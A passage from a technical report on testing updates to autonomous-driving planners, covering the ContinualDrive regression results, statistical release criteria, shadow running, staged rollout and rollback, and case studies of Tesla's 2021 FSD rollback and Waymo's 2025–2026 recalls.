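The exact McNemar test uses only the 16 scenarios whose result changed, because the other 40 don't favour either version. If the update were equally likely to lose a case as to gain one, the number of gains would behave like the number of heads in 16 coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction:

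$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{16}\approx 0.08$$

Another update broke 19 cases that had passed before and fixed 4 that had failed, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Pairing the scenarios makes the test more sensitive. A standard comparison that treats the two pass rates in the table, 57 and 43 per cent, as coming from unrelated scenarios gives a p-value of about 0.13.

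The result in the table is not significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A developer who released the update on that basis would release a version that fails 12 of the 32 scenarios its predecessor passed. Five losses and no gains would also not be significant (p = 0.06), and 40 losses with 40 gains would give a p-value of 1. The test can support a claim that an update did more harm than good, but a high p-value doesn't show that the update is harmless.

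### Seven updates to two planners

Li and colleagues' benchmark uses two research planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. Both choose the car's path and, during training, also learn to predict how nearby road users will move. In place of deployed models, the researchers started with a version of PlanTF they trained themselves and the published version of Diffusion Planner.

For the updates, they sorted recordings from the public nuPlan dataset into seven groups, named for traffic-light intersections, following another vehicle, fast cornering, driving near several vehicles, waiting for pedestrians, pick-up and drop-off areas, and standing in traffic. Each group held between 11,282 and 100,000 training examples. They trained each planner on one group after another, using one of four methods: fine-tuning of every parameter, adapters on a frozen model, adapters with replay of 512 stored examples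 from each earlier group, or adapters with gradient projection. The adapters had about 1.6 per cent as many parameters as PlanTF and 0.6 per cent as many as Diffusion Planner.

The researchers ran every combination of planner and method three times: twice in one order, with different random seeds, and once in the reverse order. They call these 24 runs the core suite. They ran eight more in a third order.

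They tested the resulting planners in closed loop on 64 scenarios of 20 seconds each, eight from each of the seven groups and eight from a group that no update included. A planner passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the drivable area in the right direction and made enough progress. It also received nuPlan's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the first run of each method, with recorded traffic, on the 56 scenarios from the seven groups.

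| Planner and update method | Final score | Change from the deployed model (95% interval) | Cases lost | Cases gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF, deployed** | 0.528 | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | −0.270 (−0.395 to −0.149) | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | −0.150 (−0.263 to −0.039) | 12 | 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | −0.074 (−0.182 to +0.036) | 9 | 5 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | −0.122 (−0.216 to −0.035) | 9 | 3 |
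| **Diffusion Planner, deployed** | 0.823 | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | −0.286 (−0.395 to −0.179) | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | −0.505 (−0.623 to −0.378) | 28 | 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | +0.005 (−0.042 to +0.062) | 1 | 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | +0.009 (−0.054 to +0.074) | 1 | 3 |

No update in the core suite measurably improved on the deployed model. The researchers compared scores and pass rates for all 24 runs, with recorded and with reactive traffic, and none of the 96 intervals for the difference lay above zero. Diffusion Planner had little room to improve because it already passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. PlanTF passed only 32 before the update, yet its closed-loop score fell in every run.

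The researchers later made the panel more than ten times as large and retested the eight final models in the table. The new panel had 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the seven groups. All eight models scored below their deployed model. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, against 0.851 before the updates. The two small gains in the table became small losses on the larger panel, but the paper gives no intervals for these results.

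Changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass also partly cancelled out in the pass rates. In the first PlanTF runs, an update changed the result in 26 to 29 per cent of the scenarios outside the group used to train it, depending on the method, but the pass rate on those scenarios changed by an average of only 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

### Lower error, worse driving

An open-loop test takes much less computation than a simulation, but approving updates by their open-loop error can let through updates that drive worse. On Li and colleagues' stored examples, a rule that accepts any update that brings the planned path closer, on average, to the human driver's would accept 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs in the core suite. All six had lower closed-loop scores and pass rates than the deployed model, with either kind of traffic. With recorded traffic, they failed between 7 and 12 of the 32 scenarios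 that the deployed model passed, and passed between 2 and 8 that it failed.

In the first PlanTF run with replay, for example, the average error over eight seconds fell by 1.5 metres, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1, but the closed-loop score worsened from 0.528 to 0.454. The interval for the change in score includes zero, so the damage is less certain than the improvement in error. A developer who checked only the error would have judged the update a success and missed the possible damage.

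An update can also increase the error while helping the planner pass more scenarios. In PlanTF's first run with adapters alone, the last update raised the error on the other groups by 1.6 metres, but the planner passed 13 more of their scenarios and still passed every one it had passed before.

Open-loop error is still useful for rejecting bad updates. It ranked the PlanTF runs in roughly the same order as the closed-loop score, and it rose sharply in all four Diffusion Planner runs that collapsed. Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests to detect a collapse and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release an update.

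### Which model to compare with

An operator needs to know whether the final model is better than the one in service. Researchers who study forgetting often use backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced with GEM, but it does not compare those two models. Like Lin and colleagues' measure of forgetting, it compares the final model's score on each earlier group with the model's score just after it learned that group.

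For any group, the change from the deployed model to the final one has two parts: the change up to the moment when the model has just learned the group, and the change after that. With seven groups, the second part is zero for the last group, because no update follows it. Backward transfer, written BWT, is the average of the second part over the other six. Averaging both parts over all seven groups gives

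$$\Delta_{\text{final}}=\Delta_{\text{learned}}+\tfrac{6}{7}\,\mathrm{BWT}$$

Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the closed-loop score had already fallen by 0.130 on average when the model had just learned each group. Backward transfer was −0.007. The formula gives

$$-0.130+\tfrac67(-0.007)=-0.136$$

which matches the published −0.135 apart from rounding. Backward transfer therefore accounts for only about 4 per cent of the loss. A team that used it as its only check would conclude that the planner had forgotten almost nothing, when the planner had become clearly worse than the one it was meant to replace. (The interval for backward transfer runs from −0.096 to +0.086, so some real forgetting is possible too.)

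In the first run of each method, the first update accounted for between 44 and 93 per cent of the fall up to the point of learning. That update used the traffic-light group, which PlanTF had trained on before deployment. An update on a familiar group should have disturbed the planner least, which suggests that the way the researchers resumed training caused much of the fall.

Losses can accumulate if developers compare each candidate only with the release just before it. If every release may fail 1 per cent of the cases that its predecessor passed, ten releases can lose almost 10 per cent of the original passes without breaking the rule. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version. In the first PlanTF run with full fine-tuning, the deployed model passed 32 scenarios, but over the seven updates the updated model failed each of them at least once. The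 final model passed 13 of the 32, but an operator who released all seven updates would have had models on the road that failed those 13 as well.

### One damaging update

In Diffusion Planner, most of the harm came from a single group, "stationary", in which the car is standing in traffic. With adapters alone, the planner showed no detectable change from the deployed model after six updates, but the seventh, on the stationary group, cut its closed-loop score by 0.468.

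Moving this group to another place in the sequence did not prevent the damage, but it changed how much of it remained at the end:

| Place of the stationary group | Rise in error on the other six groups, adapters alone | The same, with replay | Final closed-loop score, adapters alone | The same, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 8.22 m | 0.10 m | 0.318 | 0.828 |
| Fourth | 9.90 m | 0.26 m | 0.770 | 0.817 |
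| First | 9.32 m | 9.32 m | 0.776 | 0.786 |

When the group came fourth or last, replay prevented nearly all of the damage, and projection did about as well. When it came first, neither method helped, because both started with the second update. The researchers had stored nothing from the deployed model's original training, so they had nothing to replay during the first update. A company that still has its original training data could start replay with the first update.

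The last two columns also show why a final score can mislead. When the stationary group came fourth, the next update reversed the collapse, and the final score with adapters alone was only 0.046 below the score with replay. In a real fleet, however, the collapsed model from the fourth update might have been released. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score of the worst model in a sequence and the average across all models, as well as the score of the last.

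Training only a small part of the network did not protect performance on the other groups. With adapters alone, the stationary update damaged the other groups about twice as much as with full fine-tuning. Performance also collapsed with low-rank updates (LoRA), though less severely, with a final score of 0.527 when the stationary group came last.

It is unclear why this group was so harmful. Its size doesn't fully explain it, because when the researchers cut every group to 10,000 examples, the update still raised the error on the other groups by 3.9 metres, about seven times as much as the next worst update in that run. Only 4 per cent of the group's training examples are labelled "stationary in traffic", which makes it less likely that the planner learned to stand still. The researchers also left out the common step of averaging the parameters over the course of training, which they say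 could have contributed.

### Chance and order

To measure the effect of the random seed, the researchers trained each method twice in the same order with different seeds and compared the two final models. For PlanTF, the two models disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, depending on the method. With full fine-tuning, the final model from the first run differed from the deployed model on 23 scenarios, far more than the 4 on which the two runs differed. With projection, it differed from the deployed model on 12 scenarios, while the two runs differed on 13, so the changes under projection may be due as much to the random seed as to the method or the new data. Simulator noise can't explain them, because the simulator gave identical results in 2,048 repeated tests of the deployed models.

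Developers need this comparison to tell whether a method or a batch of data is to blame for a lost case. A lost case in the model they intend to release still counts as a failure, even if models trained with other seeds handle it correctly, because the vehicles will run only the released model's parameters. If that model fails to stop for a cyclist, the other models can't prevent the collision.

The order of the groups affected how the methods ranked more than the seed did. Li and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings of the four methods agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between the two seeds, tau averaged 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner. Between the original and reverse orders, it was 0.41 and −0.03. Of 83 comparisons of one method against another, only 9 had the same result with both a new seed and the reverse order.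 A developer who tests update methods on only one sequence may therefore choose one that does best only on that sequence.

The type of simulated traffic can also change the ranking. In the reverse order, PlanTF with projection had the best closed-loop score of the four methods with recorded traffic and the worst with reactive traffic. Full fine-tuning had the worst score with recorded traffic and the best with reactive traffic.

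### Training on everything together

If the damage came only from learning the groups one at a time, training on all of them together should remove it. The researchers tested this with full fine-tuning and with adapters, starting from the same deployed models. Diffusion Planner with adapters reached 0.822 after joint training, almost matching the deployed model's 0.823, compared with 0.318 after sequential updates. PlanTF with full fine-tuning reached 0.480 after joint training, compared with 0.258 after sequential updates, but its deployed model had scored 0.528.

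None of the four jointly trained models had a higher closed-loop score than its deployed model. Depending on the traffic, each still failed between 1 and 11 of the scenarios that the deployed model passed. Sequential training therefore explains much of the regression, but not why the new data did not improve performance.

### A group that no update included

Retraining can damage an ability it does not target, as happened with the eighth group, high-speed driving. PlanTF had trained on this group before deployment and passed 6 of its 8 scenarios. After full fine-tuning in the original order, it passed only 1 with either seed. Diffusion Planner initially passed all 8. After retraining in the same order, it still passed 3 or 4 with full fine-tuning and 1 or 3 with adapters alone, but all 8 with replay or projection.

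In the first run, Diffusion Planner's open-loop error on high-speed driving rose even in the protected versions, from 4.7 metres to 7.9 with replay and 7.2 with projection. More than half of this rise appeared at the first update, when the researchers also stopped averaging the parameters, so they can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of that change. Eight scenarios are too few for firm conclusions, but a test set made up only of the groups in the updates would have missed the rise.

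### How far these results apply

ContinualDrive is strong evidence that the choice of test can change the verdict on an update, but much weaker evidence that real updates usually fail. The researchers simulated the stream of updates by dividing up existing recordings rather than using data from a fleet that had encountered new conditions. PlanTF never ran in a vehicle, and the starting model failed 24 of 56 scenarios, far too many for an operator to release it.

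In all the main runs, the researchers also used the same training recipe, with 20 passes through each group at the same peak learning rate, and kept the last version even if an earlier one was better. A developer would normally tune these settings and reject bad versions. The loss at the first update suggests that this recipe may have hurt PlanTF from the start. Four of the extra runs with low-rank updates ended with higher closed-loop scores than the deployed model, but by at most 0.022, which is too little to distinguish from no change with this panel.

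The panel's small size is another limit. With 56 scenarios, a test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change only if the score moved by about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would have required about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner, instead of eight. The groups also mix different kinds of location. In the pick-up and drop-off group, all the training examples came from car parks, while nearly all the test examples showed pick-up and drop-off areas.

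*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from four further rounds of training on ReCogDrive, a driving model that combines images and language. Without replay, the model's score on the target task rose from 0.390 to 0.796, but its loss on validation data from the original tasks rose by 41.3 per cent. With 50 per cent replay of the original data, the score reached 0.767 and the loss rose by only 4.3 per cent, within the researchers' tolerance of 10 per cent. Replay therefore reduced the gain by about 7 per cent and the rise in loss by about 90 per cent.

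This may be partly because, unlike in ContinualDrive, the researchers replayed data from the original tasks and could reject a new version that did not improve the main score, so a bad update did not become the starting point for the next round. But they checked old abilities using an average loss, so the 4.3 per cent rise could hide much worse results in a few situations.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a candidate update:

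1. Before training, developers fix a set of old scenarios and record how the deployed model does on each. The set includes past incidents, ordinary driving from every important operational context, and contexts that the update doesn't concern.
2. A separate team keeps a second set hidden from the people who train the model.
3. Everyone agrees in writing how many losses of each severity are acceptable.
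4. Developers train the candidate several times with different seeds. If they update in sequence, they also try different orders.
5. They use open-loop tests to discard clear failures, then run the remaining candidates in closed loop with more than one kind of traffic.
6. They list every lost and gained case against the deployed model and against a fixed older version, and examine the serious losses one by one.
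7. The separate team runs the chosen candidate once on the hidden set.

The hidden set is necessary because developers adapt to the tests they can see. If they try 20 candidates, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking acceptable by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The hidden set also loses its value if the team tests every candidate on it, so the team has to replace the scenarios in it from time to time. Li and colleagues had no hidden set, and acknowledge that the scenarios they tested on had also informed the design of their study.

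A case that passed before the update and fails after it is a reason to investigate, since the test itself may be at fault. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns learned models of how an environment changes, recommends treating such a case like a newly failing test in a software review. Its method runs each test under several configurations and keeps every result. A count of passes can hide a loss, because a test can pass under three of four configurations both before and after an update while failing under a different one each time. For a car, the configurations could be recorded and reactive traffic, or slightly different starting speeds. A case that fails under all of them is more urgent than one that fails under a single configuration, unless that single failure is a collision with a pedestrian.

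Tolerances should depend on what happens in the lost case. The figures here are only an example:

| Worst outcome in the lost case | Acceptable losses among cases that the deployed model passed |
|---|---|
| A collision likely to injure someone | None |
| Low-speed contact with a vehicle or object | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Hard braking, or stopping in a live lane | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| A slower or less comfortable ride | No fixed limit, but no worse on average |

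Gains in one row should not offset losses in a row above it. A candidate that finishes 50 more journeys on time but hits one more cyclist has a higher pass rate, even though it makes the car more dangerous.

The size of the test set limits which tolerances developers can check. Suppose a candidate loses 2 of 1,000 old cases through hard braking. The observed rate is 0.2 per cent, but the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the true rate is about 0.6 per cent. This meets a limit of 1 in 100. Developers would need about 3,000 old cases with no losses to show that the candidate meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. The tolerance of "none" in the first row covers only the cases in the set, so meeting it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

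"No detectable change" in the average score is also too weak a standard for release, because a small enough test will rarely detect anything. Developers can instead set the largest loss they would accept and require the whole interval for the change in score to lie above that limit. Li and colleagues reported "no detectable change" for both Diffusion Planner with replay and PlanTF with replay. With a limit of −0.05, Diffusion Planner would pass on the 56 scenarios because its interval starts at −0.042, but PlanTF would fail because its interval extends down to −0.182.

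## Road evidence, staged release and rollback

The hidden test set contains only recorded or simulated scenes. Driving on the road also exposes a candidate to situations that nobody listed in advance. But serious failures are rare even in a faulty version, so an operator has to drive a long way without one before the record is good evidence of safety, and other road users share the risk during that driving.

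### How far to drive without a failure

Suppose a vehicle fails at an average rate of $r$ per mile, and that failures occur independently. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $r$, the operator needs a clean record so long that a vehicle with rate $r$ would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting $e^{-rn}=0.05$ gives

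$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far an autonomous fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the American rate, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

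A large fleet covers 275 million miles sooner, but its software changes before it finishes. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to the NHTSA figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, the distance would take more than two and a half years. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault in its release of 20 August 2025, which it began to correct on 5 November. Even if every car had run that release for all 11 weeks, the fleet would have driven 22 million miles, or 8 per cent of the distance.

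The rule is more practical for common failures. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, it requires 3.9 million miles, or about two weeks of driving for a fleet of that size.

### Whether the old version's miles count

The deployed model may already have driven 100 million miles, and counting those miles as evidence for the candidate would save years. In their safety-argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call this step a substitution. It replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, and needs a separate justification that the two are equivalent. Because an update is meant to change the model, developers have to show that the differences don't make the candidate less safe.

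Developers usually have some reason to think that a new version is safer than the one it replaces. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) examines how much weight this belief deserves. It finds that an assessor gets too optimistic a result by taking what the old version's record implies about its failure rate, assuming the same about the new version, and then adjusting for the new version's own failure-free miles, even though this method seems cautious if the new version is certainly no worse.

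In an invented example, the old version is equally likely to have 0.1 or 10 failures per million miles. If its rate is 0.1, the new version has the same rate. If its rate is 10, the new version cuts it to 1, so the new version can't be worse. The new version then drives a million miles without a failure.

| Starting assumption | Chance of the higher rate, before | Chance of the higher rate, after | Expected failures per million miles |
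|---|---|---|---|
| The old version's rates, 0.1 or 10 | 50% | 0.005% | 0.10 |
| The new version's rates, 0.1 or 1 | 50% | 29% | 0.36 |

A car that averages 10 failures per million miles would almost certainly fail at least once in a million miles, so a clean record over that distance all but rules out that rate. A car that averages one failure per million miles has more than a one-in-three chance of covering the same distance without failing. The improvement therefore made the bad case milder but also harder to detect, and an assessor who used the old version's failure rates would underestimate the new version's by a factor of 3.6.

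An update can also make the system worse. Suppose the deployed model fails seriously once in 100 million miles. Developers are 99 per cent sure that the candidate is no worse, but see a 1 per cent chance that a new fault causes a serious failure once per million miles. That chance adds $0.01\times1$ failure per million miles, or one per 100 million, which doubles the expected rate. Three million miles without a failure would reduce the chance of the new fault from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. New miles can therefore rule out a frequent new fault fairly quickly. To support a claim about very rare failures, developers still depend mostly on the old miles and on the argument that those miles still apply.

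They can narrow that argument by running old logs through the candidate. If it picks the same path as the deployed model on 99.9 per cent of 100 million logged miles, the other 100,000 miles are where they most need fresh evidence. Arguing that a component is safe because nobody changed it is riskier. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from obstructing school buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall filing, these features caused the cars to pass stopped school buses only after the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what others intended to do.

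### Shadow running

Before a candidate model controls any car, the operator can test it by shadow running, in which it runs in cars that the deployed model still drives. The candidate receives the live sensor data, makes its forecasts and picks a path, which the software logs but doesn't follow. A few seconds later, the operator can compare the forecasts with where the other road users went. This comparison is good evidence about the forecasts because it uses current traffic and includes the perception system's real errors, which many simulators leave out. Shadow running also adds little risk, provided the extra computing doesn't slow the driving software.

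Developers then look for moments when the candidate would have driven differently. If that happens once per 100 miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week produces 20,000 cases a week. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 667 hours, so software has to sort them by how much harm the candidate's choice might have done.

Shadow running doesn't show the effects of the candidate's choices, because the deployed model controls the car. Suppose the candidate would steer 2 centimetres too far to the left at every step, with ten steps a second. The deployed model keeps the car in the right place, so the log shows an error of 2 centimetres each time. If the candidate were in control, the car could be a metre off after five seconds, unless the candidate corrected the error. The car could also reach situations that it never does under the deployed model, which is the problem that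 Ross and colleagues analysed.

The log also doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the candidate. If the candidate would enter a gap at a merge and the deployed model waits, the log shows the driver behind continuing at the same speed, but not whether that driver would have braked if the vehicle had merged. Developers can simulate the scene from the moment the models disagree, but the result depends on how the simulated traffic behaves.

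Shadow running can still reveal the first wrong choice. If the candidate model would pull away from a stopped school bus when the deployed model would wait, the log records the difference before any car acts on the candidate's choice. The operator will catch the error only if its shadow cars encounter stopped school buses and its reviewers recognise how serious the difference is.

### Releasing in stages

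In a staged release, the operator lets the candidate drive a few cars and adds more cars as evidence accumulates. The table shows how long each stage must run to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a fault at least once, if every car drives 200 miles a day.

| How often the fault appears | Miles needed | 100 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles | 4,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 1.5 days | 4 hours | 1 hour |
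| Once per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 15 days | 1.5 days | 9 hours |
| Once per million miles | 3 million | 150 days | 15 days | 4 days |
| Once per 100 million miles | 300 million | 41 years | 4 years | 1 year |

The larger fleet finds the fault sooner but also exposes more people to it. On average, either fleet drives the same distance before the fault first appears, but the larger one drives further while staff notice the fault and stop the release. If this takes two days, 4,000 cars drive another 1.6 million miles. A fault that appears once per 10,000 miles would then occur 160 more times, compared with four more times in a fleet of 100 cars. A small first stage can therefore catch common faults while exposing few people to them. An operator that won't wait 150 days will probably discover a once-in-a-million-miles fault only after most of the fleet has the update, so it has to keep monitoring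 the cars after the release is complete.

Counting warning signs that occur more often than crashes, such as hard braking, can shorten the wait. If the deployed model brakes hard once per 10,000 miles, a candidate that is no different should do so about 10 times in 100,000 miles, which 100 cars cover in five days. By chance, it would brake hard 20 or more times in only about one in 300 such trials. Fifteen hard stops would be much weaker evidence of a difference, because 15 or more would occur by chance in about 8 per cent of trials. The operator also has to run both versions in the same districts on the same days, or a week of rain could look like a fault in the candidate. A change in hard braking doesn't always mean a change in crashes, since a candidate might brake less because it fails to notice hazards.

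Mileage alone also gives little information about the conditions the cars drove in. Cars in a first stage that runs in July will encounter few school buses, however far they drive. Operators can stage a release by place and type of road as well as by number of cars. Waymo extended its Bay Area service this way, from San Francisco in August 2024 down to Mountain View by June 2025, before it opened freeways to passengers in November. Baron reported at that launch, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that the company's engineers had warned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both contributed to a ban a year later.

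Before each stage, the operator should decide which events will stop the release, and keep the deployed model ready to reinstall. Reinstalling it is called a rollback. The old version's maps and settings have to work when it is reinstalled, and any faults it had will return. A rollback would not have helped in Phoenix in 2023, because the version already in service mispredicted the motion of a towed pickup.

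### Tesla's rollback in October 2021

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta (firmware 2021.36.5.2) to a limited group of customers. The system assists a human driver, who has to stay attentive. The next morning, customers began to complain of false collision warnings and unprompted emergency braking, Tesla reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

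Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and automatic braking, restored the nearest available software version, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had found the cause. They tested a corrected version overnight and began installing it on Monday morning. The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 29 October, listed 17 of 11,704 cars as still uncorrected. Tesla later raised its count of affected cars to 11,728. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

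Tesla's update disrupted communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them sleeps. The neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently, which could produce negative velocities for nearby vehicles and trigger the brakes. Tesla's account doesn't suggest that training had damaged the networks. Testing the networks on recorded video would probably have missed the fault, as would a simulation that started with both chips awake. Operators therefore need to test the complete software on the vehicle's own computer, including during startup and waking from standby.

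Limiting the update to beta customers protected the many other Teslas on the road, but the first stage could have been smaller. Tesla received 39 reports that may relate to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a release to 500 cars would have produced one or two reports over the same two days, which is enough to detect a fault only if somebody investigates single complaints. The rapid response also left some cars without automatic braking, a safety function, until the correction arrived.

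### The school-bus release

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest public example of a prediction update that made existing behaviour worse. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. After the August 2025 release, a Waymo could stop or slow for the bus, then drive on because its software determined that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. In the filing published by NHTSA, Waymo reported that the features for not obstructing such vehicles were older, but that "this behavior only manifested" with that release. Waymo did not disclose whether the changed prediction method involved a retrained model.

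The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case of the fault occurred on 22 September. Waymo links 12 police citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Over those 51 days, at 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 14.6 million miles, or 1.2 million per citation. At that rate, an operator would need about 3.6 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one citation. The entire fleet would take nearly two weeks to drive that far, and a first stage with a twentieth of the cars would take more than eight months. These figures are rough, because citations undercount the fault and school buses run only on school days, but they suggest that a small first stage was unlikely to reveal the fault. A simulation of a car waiting beside a stopped bus could have exposed it much sooner, if the scene also led the software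 to conclude that the car was in the way.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing more frequent violations. On 30 October, the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. Staging protects against a bad correction but leaves the fault in the remaining cars for longer. The filing doesn't mention a rollback. The previous version would presumably have behaved better beside school buses, but a rollback would also have removed whatever the August release improved.

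The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had solved the school bus problem, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Waymo replied that its updates had brought the cars "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". But the district counted at least five violations after the reported fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

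Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents that prompted it happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At the earlier rate of about 1.6 citations a week, there would have been more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since then. The cars' behaviour has therefore probably improved a great deal, unless fewer districts were recording violations. The timing suggests that the November 2025 correction was incomplete and that later changes produced much of the improvement.

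The August release may not explain every earlier violation either. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that schools there had counted six incidents "since May" 2025. Any incidents before the release must have had another cause.

### Floods and freeways

Waymo first restricted where its cars could drive after they had problems with floods and freeway construction in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WFTV's *Orlando-area Waymo vehicles affected by software recall*. On the day of the accident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 affected cars off faster roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. It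 was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

This restriction was quick to impose, but it could work only where Waymo predicted the flooding. In May, the company also had to suspend service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

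Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones again after each of the company's first three responses to the problem. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that his car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Waymo attributed the seven cars' behaviour to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. It stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software between 16 and 29 June.

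Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) did not report the return until late July. A gradual reopening would explain the gap, but Waymo describes no stages in its filing.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) to reduce the cars' exposure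 to closures. On 9 November, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". By 17 November, Waymo had suspended freeway service nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered this service in five of its 13 operating areas. A complete suspension is more reliable than the narrower restriction of 6 November because it doesn't require anyone to know which lanes are closed.

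### When an officer disappears from view

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and follows a collision on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A crash report to NHTSA describes an 8 mph collision in Austin, with no reported injuries, that may be the same one.

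Waymo's car seems to have stopped acting on the officer's signal too soon, whereas in Cruise's 2023 collision with a bus, the software relied too long on a prediction about something it could no longer detect. Retraining a model to correct one of these errors could easily cause the other, so developers should test for both.

Waymo began installing the correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The accounts of this recall mention no restriction on driving near police officers in the meantime. Like tow trucks, officers directing traffic are hard to map in advance.

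The five recalls compare as follows:

| Problem | Vehicles | Release named as the origin | First response | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 20 August 2025 | Software correction | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | None | Restriction by map and weather | In development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | None | Restriction on freeway driving | 16–29 June 2026 |
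| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None in press accounts | Narrower ODD, then no freeways | In development in November 2026 |
| Police directions | 4,488 | None in press accounts | Software correction | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

Only the school-bus fault has a known starting release. For the flood and construction recalls, Waymo gives a range of software dates that begins in March 2022, which suggests a long-standing gap in the system's abilities but doesn't prove one. The published counts of closed-lane incidents begin on 1 October, so a later release may have undone part of the June correction, or the correction may never have covered these cases. Investigators would need the incident rate for each software version to tell which.

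### The safety record

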